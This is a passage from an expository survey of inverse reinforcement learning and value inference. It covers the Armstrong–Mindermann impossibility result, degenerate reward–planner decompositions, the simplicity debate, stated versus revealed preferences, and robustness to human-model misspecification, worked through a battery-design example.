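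The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose that under a reward function R, the best course of action is worth M, the worst is worth m, and the solver's is worth G. The solver's regret is then M − G. Under −R, the solver's action is worth −G and the best available one is worth −m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m proves the theorem that, whatever the solver does, its worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any course of action could have.

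By Theorem 1, any record that fits a goal also fits its opposite. Suppose a goal gives design D a value of 1 and design E a value of −1. Whatever the solver develops, its losses under this goal and its opposite add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. This is the two-worlds bound again with Δ = 2, where the two worlds have opposite goals but identical data.

A reviewer of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann remarked that the bound is Everitt and colleagues' theorem with the planner in place of the faulty signal, and that the new part is the argument about simplicity. That seems fair. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising, since allowing every possible error leaves no connection between what the robot observes and what is good. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a variant in which the goal may be to spend time in one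 state or to spend time in another. The best policy alternates between the two and loses half of the attainable value whichever goal is right.

All these bounds concern the worst case. An engineer who gives the opposite goal a probability of one in a million won't worry about it. What could justify such a probability is an open question, and the usual answer is that some explanations are simpler than others.

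### Three decompositions nobody would accept

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three decompositions they call degenerate, which fit any policy but which no one would take seriously. For the van maker, they look like this.

| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for every choice | Takes B if available and C otherwise, whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 for taking B if available and C otherwise, 0 for any other choice | Takes the choice with the highest immediate reward |
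| Doubly negated | −1 for taking B if available and C otherwise, 0 for any other choice | Takes the choice with the lowest immediate reward |

Each of these teams reproduces the van maker's log exactly. The indifferent team wants nothing and takes B out of something like reflex. The greedy team wants only to do what it does, a solution Cao and colleagues also mentioned. The doubly negated team consistently does what it hates.

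These descriptions of the team would lead a solver to behave very differently. For the indifferent team, no design is better than any other, so the solver has no reason to avoid one that catches fire. For the greedy team, the solver should provide whatever the team would have taken without advice, because nothing the team does can be a mistake. If an engineer misreads a toxicity report, the misreading becomes part of the goal. For the doubly negated team, the solver should develop the designs the team would turn down.

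### Why shorter explanations don't exclude them

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, normally gets rid of hypotheses like these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A very short program can output a million nines in a row, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves.

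The *intended pair* is the decomposition that people would endorse on reflection. Its shortest program might be a million bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function makes the program compute the policy. Adding another to create a planner that returns this policy whatever its input, with a reward of 0, produces the indifferent pair. If these additions take 100 bits, the shortest program for the indifferent pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long.

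The greedy pair is also built from the policy. Its reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, and its planner needs little more than a loop that keeps the best action found so far. Adding two minus signs then gives the doubly negated pair. We can start these constructions from any decomposition, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are always close to the minimum complexity, however complicated the person is.

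How close the degenerate pairs are in complexity to the simplest compatible pair depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character 0 could stand for the intended pair while every other pair required a very long program. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if the constructions above, and flipping the signs of any pair, never add more than c bits. Their proposition is that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. They rely on intuition for how low c must be, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

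The size of c matters because, under the usual conversion from description length to probability, each extra bit halves a pair's probability. A pair 100 bits longer than another therefore starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. If the intended pair were the shortest and the degenerate ones were 100 bits longer, Occam's razor would strongly favor the intended pair. The same reviewer objected that the constant in the draft might be large, and that the number of pairs within that distance of the minimum grows exponentially with it. So the proposition alone doesn't show that Occam's razor fails to identify the intended pair. To show that, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the intended pair to be well above the minimum length.

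Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalising running time counts against the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for each action it considers, but the indifferent planner runs it only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is always 0, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a mixture could still pass, such as a team that is indifferent on odd dates and greedy on even ones. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect the intended pair to be simpler than such mixtures.

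### A goal and its exact opposite

The degenerate pairs are easy to exclude by hand, and Armstrong has said that two bits of information would be enough. The negated version of the intended pair is harder to exclude because it is as complex as the intended pair itself.

For any planner p, define its negative −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so that −p flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then proceeds as p would. Applied to −R, it gives p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. So if a planner with the team's real biases, paired with a preference for cheap cells, explains the log, then its negative, paired with a preference for expensive cells, explains it too. The two pairs differ only by two minus signs, so in a c-reasonable language their lengths differ by at most c.

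The minus signs make the negated pair slightly longer in some languages, but not in all. Engineers describe the same controller as maximising a reward or minimising a cost, and "take the largest" is no shorter than "take the smallest". We read the maximised quantity as the goal because we assume that people generally pursue what they want. That assumption is very safe, but we can't derive it from description length.

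An appendix to the paper gives an example in which both readings are ordinary. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have gone by the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he had the tens. Her call is rational under either explanation, even though the two goals are opposites in this hand.

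We could tell which is true if we could read Alice's algorithm and found a step that estimated her chances from the cards. But we would need to know that the step really does this, and the steps in a brain aren't labelled. In practice, people would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already rely on many assumptions of this kind when we judge other people's behaviour.

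### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann prove Theorem 1, the regret bound, and the claim that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum in a reasonable language. They present the remaining step, that the intended pair is *not* near the minimum, as a conjecture. Proving it would require a definition of which decompositions people would endorse, and such a definition would practically solve the original problem, so they give three arguments for the conjecture instead.

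Human irrationality is complicated. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair has to give the exact size of this effect in every situation and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

People also disagree about what counts as irrational. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a classic puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The division of a person's behaviour into goals and irrationality that someone endorses therefore depends partly on who is judging, and the person's policy doesn't contain that information.

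Philosophers and economists have long looked for a way to infer people's values from their behaviour, but nobody has found a simple one.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), however, argues that values have a structure that makes them predictable, because people value many things as means to others. If Miriam gets a flu jab, we can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she doesn't want flu. Similarly, a short list of final goals might generate the van maker's views on thousands of cells. This could make the reward function much shorter, but the planner would be as long as before. Inferring from the jab that Miriam doesn't want flu also already assumes that she is reasonably good at choosing means to her ends.

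### The comparison with physics

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C. This problem also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be empty and the only law could be "E happens", or the initial conditions could contain all of E and the laws could do nothing. Both solutions are only slightly longer than the shortest program for E. Physics is also complicated, and physicists have worked on it for centuries without finishing. If these considerations show that Occam's razor can't identify goals, they should also show that it can't identify the laws of nature, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

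Kokotajlo also pointed to a gap in the argument. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so even the shortest of them is slightly longer than the shortest description of the policy. That description may be the intended planner applied to the intended reward function. For example, ten designs give 1,013 menus of two or more. We could describe a thrifty team's policy by listing its choice from each menu, but it is much shorter to give the ten prices and the rule "take the cheapest". The indifferent planner would then be "ignore the reward and take the cheapest", which is the intended explanation plus an unnecessary instruction. A search from the shortest program upwards would find the intended pair first.

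If that is right, the three arguments do not establish their conclusion. The intended pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a very complicated policy. The pair does contain information that the policy lacks, but every program contains information that its output lacks, and a program is not necessarily longer than the shortest description of its output.

Armstrong answered the comparison with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. A theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts is worse than Einstein's, but a physicist could use it without ever making a different prediction, so choosing it would do no harm. By contrast, two sets of preferences can predict the same behaviour and still lead to vastly different worlds if an AI system maximises them. One reader gave the example of a system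 that sees someone drink coffee every morning and never take heroin. It might conclude that the person would rather not need the coffee. It might equally conclude that the person wants heroin, since people who try it tend to want more, and is making a mistake by abstaining.

Armstrong responded to the gap in the argument by considering biases. We can use the intended pair to compute how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the person never falls short under the indifferent and greedy pairs and always does under the doubly negated pair. The program for the intended pair must therefore be long enough to produce both the policy and a detailed description of the person's biases. Armstrong compared it to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, which must be larger than a file containing only one,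 unless the second picture follows from the first.

Kokotajlo thought this argument begged the question, because if the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, the map of biases adds no extra complexity. Armstrong granted that this was possible, but no one had found a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, and he took that as evidence against it.

Kokotajlo seems to be right as a matter of logic, because the proofs don't rule out that the intended pair is the shortest. The long history of failure is weak evidence for the conjecture, since nobody has had a person's complete policy to work from. The disagreement between judges is better evidence. If two cultures endorse different decompositions of the same behaviour, the shortest can match at most one of them, and there is no obvious reason why it should match either. Kokotajlo doesn't believe that simplicity is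 enough either. He expects the shortest account of a human being to have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward, and he expects that people will have to argue about which parts an AI system should serve and which it should correct.

### Predicting people and improving on them

A commenter on Kokotajlo's objection distinguished prediction from counterfactuals, which explains much of the disagreement. Predicting what someone will do doesn't require a decomposition, and Occam's razor may work well for that, but counterfactuals do require one. Kokotajlo had noticed a similar problem in physics. If the only law is "E happens", then publishing the nuclear launch codes would have changed nothing. The commenter agreed that a theory of physics chosen only for its brevity and fit to the data would probably fail at counterfactuals too. If it succeeded, the commenter would credit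 the world really running on simple laws that hold whatever the starting point, but would be astonished to learn that people's behaviour really comes from trying to maximise a reward function in their heads.

A complete policy already includes some counterfactuals, such as what the battery team would do if the subsidy ended or a laboratory announced that the chance of toxicity was 30%. It does not include what the team would do with a better planner, or whether the team's choice before or after the announcement is closer to what it wants.

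An adoption record is far from a complete policy, so even the first kind of counterfactual takes some extrapolation. A decomposition can help with this even if it isn't the true one. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 result that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. But results of this sort hold the planner fixed, so they help predict responses to new prices and taxes but don't help decide which of the team's choices are mistakes.

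Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's observation that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the comparison to choices between AI answers, which may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, or may be attempts to influence what the system does next. It argues that more choices can't reveal which of these ought to count. The comparison is inexact because whether a team wants cheap cells is arguably a fact about the team rather than about what ought to be, and theorem 1 holds either way. Hume's point applies more directly to the later question of which of the team's wants a solver should act on if they conflict.

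Some philosophers would say that the missing assumption is part of what "wanting" means. David Lewis asked how we could work out a man's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him alone. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) explains his answer that everyday psychology presumes a "modicum of rationality", and that beliefs and desires are whatever states play the roles it assigns them. On this view, we can't suppose that a team hates everything it does, because nothing that worked like that would count as wanting. This rules out the degenerate pairs, and probably the negated one. But Lewis let the interpreter use the man's physical make-up and evolutionary history, which provide much more information than a policy. He also thought that everyday psychology is vague about unusual cases.

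Lewis needed a similar assumption in physics. He took the laws of nature to be the system that best combines simplicity with strength, but saw that a made-up predicate F, true of things only in worlds exactly like ours, would make "everything is F" a very short and very strong law. He therefore admitted only predicates that stand for natural properties. So even in physics, simplicity works only in a suitable language, and the data don't determine which language that is. Kokotajlo's parallel holds up to this point, but it suggests that both fields need an extra assumption rather than that neither does.

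### How much the missing assumption has to do

Theorem 1 still holds, and none of the replies disputes it. Simplicity might favour the intended pair, but no one has shown that it does, and any advantage over the negated pair would be small and would depend on the language. Inferring goals from behaviour therefore requires further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must already share many of them, since they routinely judge what others want and often agree.

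Readers of Armstrong's earlier essay thought that very few extra assumptions were needed to separate goals from irrationality. One reader had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when they could have injured themselves with it. This single example seems enough to reject the theory that people do the opposite of what they want. The reader proposed adding a few more constraints of this kind, such as requiring that the reward function be simple and that the planner pursue it effectively. Armstrong agreed that each constraint excludes some bad candidates, but argued that very many would remain and that excluding them all would in effect mean writing the reward function by hand. The reader answered that one constraint can remove a whole class of candidates at once.

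An example from economics shows how much we can infer from a small assumption. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes a woman who accepts worse odds to bet on tails after six heads in a row. If we assume only that she values money equally however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is due, which is a mistake. Now suppose that after six heads she also asks for blueberries if the coin shows tails and huckleberries if it shows heads. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she presumably prefers blueberries. We could instead say that she enjoys betting on a change, but that would explain nothing else she does and would not help us infer which berries she prefers. Simplicity is useful here once the assumption about money has revealed the mistake.

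For the van maker, the same approach quickly rules out implausible explanations, such as that the team wants expensive cells but keeps failing to buy them. It's much harder to tell whether the team wants cheap cells or wants high energy density but thinks A's figure is a misprint. Both goals are sensible and both explanations fit the team's choices, and the second requires only that the team wrongly suspects an ordinary typing error. Yet a helpful solver would leave the team alone in the first case and tell it in the second that A really does store 300 Wh/kg.

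## Where assumptions about the chooser come from and what wrong ones cost

To tell whether the van maker wants cheap cells or distrusts A's energy figure, a solver needs a normative assumption, which defines what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. The solver's developers can write this assumption into the program, teach it by example, or look for it in a source other than the log. Any of these methods may produce a wrong assumption, so it matters a good deal whether a small error in the assumption leads to a small or a large error in the inferred goal.

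### Stipulating how people err

The easiest option is to assume a noise model, usually the Boltzmann formula. It takes one line of code and fully specifies the planner. But it treats every mistake as random, and people often err in a consistent direction.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. An analyst who assumes only that people make random errors has no reason to prefer this explanation to the theory that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

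Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming random error. Suppose a student spends long nights writing, and the analyst assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards. The analyst would then infer that the student enjoys the writing itself, and an assistant trying to help might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Researchers have built more realistic models of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention one from 2016 for people who discount hyperbolically and one from 2018 for people who are sensitive to risk. They don't expect anyone to fully model how preferences lead to behaviour, since that would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

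### Learning the planner from known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated people walking through 14 × 14 mazes with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Of the six kinds of walker, one planned perfectly, one looked only a few steps ahead, two discounted hyperbolically, and two misjudged the risk of slipping sideways. They simulated each kind with and without Boltzmann noise.

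One method assumes we know the walkers' goals in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. A neural network receives a maze and a reward function, and learns to output the walker's moves. The researchers then freeze the network and adjust the reward function for each remaining maze until the network's moves match the observed ones. The known goals take the place of a normative assumption because they show which moves were mistakes.

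Another method does not require any goals to be known in advance, but it assumes that people are close to optimal. It first trains a network to plan perfectly, then adjusts the network and its estimate of the rewards together to fit people's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly for the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the best possible true reward the plan earned. The table below shows their results averaged over the six kinds of walker.

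| Where the planner comes from | Walkers without noise | Walkers with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to plan with Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Network adjusted from a random start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact perfect planner, no network | 96% | 48% |

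Learning the planner was safer than assuming one, since neither learned version failed badly when the walkers changed. But when the walkers had no noise, an exact planner that ignored their biases beat every network. Shah and colleagues concluded that using a network as a planner hurt more than learning the biases helped. Networks have improved since 2019, so that result may well be different now.

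The network with a random start, which had no built-in assumption about how well people plan, predicted 72% of the perfect walker's moves in new mazes, against 64% for the network that started from perfect planning. But the rewards it inferred earned only 3% of the possible total, compared with 88% for the other network's, so it learned almost nothing about goals despite predicting moves better.

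A solver's developers could look for cases with known goals, such as a design contest that scores cells only on cost. They would learn how engineers misjudge costs in a contest, but would have to assume that the same engineers misjudge them in the same way at work. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Their experiment also used simulated walkers, so it doesn't show how stable real people's biases are.

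### Labels and the written record

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, asks how much a few labelled examples would help. Someone might label anchoring as a bias, or people as at least weakly rational. For a battery solver, they might label it a mistake to choose a cell because it comes first on the list, but not a mistake to dislike toxic cells.

In his optimistic scenario, an algorithm needs only a handful of labels to get a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then learn more about preferences from the large amount people have written about motives in psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. This lets it sort behaviour into preferences, beliefs and biases in roughly the way people do.

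The writing can't do this without the labels, because an algorithm could treat everyone as perfectly rational and every text as a strategic move, like a dishonest politician's speech. That interpretation fits all human behaviour and writing as well as any other.

In the pessimistic scenario, even with the labels, the algorithm learns nothing from a psychology paper except that a person wrote it. It forms categories that match the labelled examples but misclassify other cases, and each correction helps only a little. Making the algorithm more intelligent wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't make up for wrong labels in an image-recognition task.

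Armstrong takes this scenario seriously because preferences and biases may not form two tidy groups. He thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste. A diner pays more for soup on a cold day, and a buyer pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number. In both cases the circumstances change what someone will pay, but we call the first a taste and the second a bias. Anchoring has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. Some biases may therefore be more like preferences than like other biases, which makes it hard to generalise from a few labels.

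Inferring people's values from what they say also requires prior knowledge about people. Armstrong's example is a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war as war is worse than peace. Before treating it as evidence of human preferences, a sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through, and what has changed since. To answer, they would use what they already know about how people come to say such things, but the algorithm was supposed to learn this from reading.

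### With and without a theory of mind

All this feels easy to people because they have a *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Armstrong suggests it works largely by empathy, with people projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto the person they are watching.

This makes the intended decomposition simple only for those who have a human theory of mind. A program that can call on one needs just a short instruction to apply it to the van maker's choices, while any other program has to spell out everything the ability contains, including which biases people have and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging irrationality to social skills, which seem simple to us but are very hard to write down as an algorithm.

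Anyone who builds a theory of mind into a program also has to decide whose theory to use. Even one person's judgements may be inconsistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people judge their own values.

A solver trained only on battery chemistry has no theory of mind and no training data about motives. Its developers can give it a noise model. They can also label some choices as mistakes, but without any knowledge of motives, the solver could only extend those labels to chemically similar choices. It could learn a planner only if someone supplied cases with known goals. The developers could also use it to put questions to the team, but they would have to write the questions and decide what the answers meant.

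A solver built on a language model has been trained on psychology papers, novels and millions of ordinary remarks about why somebody did something. If we describe a team that rejects a cell because it suspects a misprint, the model will usually explain the rejection as most readers would. Armstrong's optimistic scenario therefore looks much more plausible for this solver than for the chemistry-only one, at least in familiar cases.

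That doesn't settle the unfamiliar cases. A language model learns to predict what people write, and people write flattery, excuses and adverts as well as honest accounts of their motives. If it can tell these apart, it has some version of the human ability, and its judgements will reflect the people whose writing it learned from. If it can tell them apart only in cases that people often discuss, it may misjudge choices that nobody has written about, as in the pessimistic scenario. Such a solver also contains the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant want left out of some advanced systems.

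### Asking people as well as watching them

The developers could also ask the van maker, "If A really stored 300 Wh/kg, would you take it?" A team that wants density but suspects a misprint should say yes, and a thrifty team should say no. These answers are *stated preferences*, while the log records *revealed preferences*. Economists have long distrusted stated preferences because people often don't do what they say they would.

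Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, show that people's stated preferences can be useful even if they are badly wrong. Their method uses stated preferences to sort people into types and takes the actual choices from the record.

Suppose a solver gives finished battery-pack drawings to any team that asks for them, and its developers want to know how much the drawings increase adoption. Half the teams are keen and half are reluctant.

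| Team | Requests drawings | Adopts with drawings | Adopts without | Stated chance of adopting with drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 80% | 90% | 70% | 99% |
| Reluctant | 20% | 40% | 10% | 80% |

In the log, 80% of teams with drawings adopt the cell, compared with 22% of teams without them. Most of this 58-percentage-point gap exists because keen teams are more likely to request drawings. Adoption would be 65% if every team had drawings and 40% if none did, so the drawings raise adoption by 25 points.

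Both kinds of team exaggerate, and the reluctant ones say 80% when the truth is 40%. But the answers still show which kind each team is. If D is 1 when a team adopts and 0 when it doesn't, the average adoption rate if every team were in situation x is

μ(x) = sum over answers p of P(D = 1 | x, p) × P(p)

Among teams with drawings, 90% of those that answer "99%" adopt, compared with 40% of those that answer "80%". Half of all teams give each answer, so μ is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%, as it should be.

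The formula works only if whatever makes teams both request drawings and adopt cells also determines their answers, so that teams that differ in this respect answer differently. For each answer, some teams must have drawings and others must not. If reluctant teams said 99% to please the developers, the answers would no longer distinguish them from other teams, and the method would fail.

Surveys are often anonymous, so the developers may be unable to match answers to choices. Méango and colleagues derive the range of possible results in this case. In the example, the log alone shows that the adoption rate if everyone received drawings must lie between 40% and 90%. With an anonymous survey that still records who requested drawings, the range narrows to 50–87.5%. If we also assume that teams with higher stated chances adopt at least as often as teams with lower ones, it narrows to 50–80%.

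Vague answers lose information even when the developers can match them. If the survey asked teams only for a range such as 80–100%, both kinds of team would tick the same box. Méango and colleagues prove that such answers add no information to the log without further assumptions, unless everyone who ticked a given box and was in the relevant situation made the same choice.

One test of the method used a survey of older Americans. In 2016, respondents under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor, and the 2018 survey recorded what had happened. Going by the stated chances, poor health made people about 24 percentage points more likely to be out of work. Estimates from actual choices were smaller, and estimates that combined both sources were close to the ones from choices. If the method's assumptions hold, errors in people's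 forecasts of their own behaviour were a bigger problem here than other differences between people in good and poor health. The next section compares stated and revealed preferences for AI answers in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models.

This method predicts what people would do in a new situation, including their mistakes. A team that misreads toxicity reports will presumably still misread them when it has drawings, and nothing in the formula identifies this as an error.

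In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests finding people's errors by comparing their actions with their judgments of those actions, since people sometimes disapprove of what they do. If their preferences and beliefs are the same when they act and when they judge, any difference between the action and the judgment must come from bias. For example, people discount the future more heavily in what they do than in what they say. Armstrong called the suggestion useful.

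Comparing what people do with what they approve of still requires a normative assumption, namely that biases vary more between acting and approving than preferences do. The comparison can't reveal a bias that affects both in the same way. For example, engineers who wrongly think A's figure is a misprint will reject A and also approve of having rejected it. When people's actions and approval disagree, someone has to decide which is closer to what they want. Martin expects the comparison to reduce the number of labels needed, but thinks how much it would help has to be measured.

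### Which errors the theorems tolerate

Whatever the source, the assumed planner will differ somewhat from the real one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines when this difference is harmless. Let f be the model that the analyst assumes and g the process by which people really choose. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward function is R, the analyst observes g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). The model f is *robust* to misspecification with g if every such R′ is close enough to R.

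The full definition also requires that f differ from g, give good answers when it is correct, and be able to produce any behaviour that g can. In the 2022 paper, the two reward functions are "close enough" only if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that acting on one reward function instead of the other loses only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A model of the chooser is ε-robust if the reward function inferred with it is always within a distance ε of the true one.

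For an analyst who assumes Boltzmann noise, the two papers give these results.

| What the analyst gets wrong | What is still guaranteed |
|---|---|
| The noise level β | The order of all policies |
| The shape of the noise, if the best action is still the most common | The optimal policies |
| The discount rate γ | Nothing useful, however small the error |
| The transition probabilities | Nothing useful, however small the error |

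A wrong noise level is harmless because, as with single choices, it only rescales the rewards. But β must be the same in every state, so the result doesn't cover a team that takes much more care over cells than over cooling plates.

The result about the shape of the noise is weaker but still useful. It covers many kinds of biased people, provided they choose the best option more often than any other single option. By contrast, in the 2022 analysis, the model that assumes perfect rationality isn't robust to any misspecification.

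A 2024 theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that if the assumed discount rate γ is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. In 2022, they had expected that a small error would probably lead to a similar reward function, but left the question open.

The product team from the earlier section shows how this happens. It has a γ of 0.9, gets 20 for building a van with B and 10 for building one with C, and doesn't care about the cells themselves. If the analyst assumes a γ of 0.8, the following rewards fit the team's behaviour exactly.

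| Action | Inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Adopt B | 161 |
| Build a van with B | −180 |
| Shelve B | −200 |
| Adopt C | 0 |
| Build a van with C | 10 |
| Shelve C | 0 |

At γ = 0.8, adopting B and building the van is worth 161 − 0.8 × 180 = 17, and the same plan with C is worth 8. The difference of 9 matches the real one, so the analyst sees nothing wrong. But at the team's real γ of 0.9, B is worth 161 − 0.9 × 180 = −1 and C is worth 9. A solver planning for the team with these rewards and the right discount rate would recommend the wrong cell.

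The large numbers come from potential shaping, which cancels only at the discount rate γ that the analyst assumed. A smaller error in γ leaves the same remainder if the numbers are larger. Errors in transition probabilities have a similar effect. In the earlier certification example, a gain of 1,000 from a pass and an equal loss from a failure cancel if the analyst assumes that half of all cells pass. If 51% actually pass, the gain and loss together have an expected value of 20, as much as a whole van.

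A sensible analyst would reject these rewards in favour of the product team's real rewards plus a bonus of 1 for adopting B, which also fit the behaviour at γ = 0.8. The theorem covers the worst case over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate reward functions may avoid that case. For instance, if only one event has any reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policy is best. But the restriction is another assumption about the person, which the true reward function has to satisfy. Analysts also can't avoid such errors by measuring γ carefully, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

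The 2024 paper also proves that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann one, is robust to all small changes in behaviour. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance measure doesn't account for how strong the preferences are. A nearly indifferent team might take A 50.1% of the time, and a tiny change could make that 49.9%. The inferred preference would then reverse, which counts as the greatest possible distance, the same as a reversal that would ruin the firm, even though the team hardly cares.

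### Small errors in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a bad case but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that the reward function depends on parameters θ, which the analyst estimates by choosing the values that make the observed behaviour most likely. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the assumed choice probabilities are exactly right and grows as they get worse.

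Their worst-case theorem concerns actions that can take any value in a range, such as the thickness of an electrode. For any set of observations and any assumed model, some real person could differ arbitrarily little from the model in every situation and still lead the analyst to a θ whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

The proof relies on a chooser with a very specific quirk. Suppose a team chooses an electrode 71.3 micrometres thick, and the analyst infers that the team likes thick electrodes. But the team actually likes thin ones and has an irrational attraction to thicknesses very close to 71.3 micrometres. The quirk covers such a narrow range that it barely changes the team's overall behaviour, yet it accounts for everything in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match exactly the choices that happened to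 be observed.

They then prove that the error is limited if the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of θ, for the real person and for the model. Roughly, as a parameter increases, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. If c measures how strongly the curve bends, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

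The average includes only mistakes about situations the person encounters. Under this condition, a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error in their inferred goals. The condition excludes the invented quirk, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which it doesn't hold.

For people whose discount rate differs from the assumed one, the theorem shows that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in γ. This means the error shrinks as the model improves, but the bound is loose and gives little indication of how large the error is. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and an assumed γ of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of about 3.6. A model that gave a 3% chance to something the person always does would be within that limit.

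In experiments with three small grid worlds, simulated people could walk to a distant goal, whose value the analyst had to infer, or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Some underestimated the risk of slipping and others undervalued the future, but the analyst assumed that neither group was biased. The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence between assumed and actual behavior, but less than proportionally, and small divergences led to small errors. Results were similar in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game in which the analyst had to infer the position of the landing pad.

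Ten real people also played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed good piloting would infer the wrong position for the pad. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-perfect pilot to create models of the players of varying accuracy. The error in the pad's inferred position shrank as the mixture came closer to the imitation.

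This is good evidence that small errors don't have to be disastrous, but the test was fairly easy. Each experiment had one unknown number, and the models improved by moving straight towards the right answer. Researchers who replace one theory of human error with another may not improve so steadily.

Skalse and Abate (2024) also object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. Two reward functions that are both close to zero can be almost equal by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. If one reward function is a large multiple of another, the two can be far apart but rank all policies the same way. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single set of parameters fits the data best, which excludes the potential shaping behind the worst results for the discount rate.

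The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A tiny error about the planner can be ruinous if the candidate goals can be any reward function, but it will probably do little harm if they differ only in a few well-chosen numbers, such as the weights on cost, density and toxicity. That protection is lost if the true goal isn't among the candidates, as when the van maker prefers B because of a subsidy rule that no set of weights can express.

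*Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, compares larger errors. In randomly generated problems and a driving simulation, assuming Boltzmann noise for a person with some other bias made the inferences far worse. But in many cases, an analyst who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. For a short-sighted driver, even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. A solver's developers may therefore find it more useful to learn that engineers tend to distrust surprising figures than to estimate precisely how often they do.

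## What has been recovered from real choices between AI outputs

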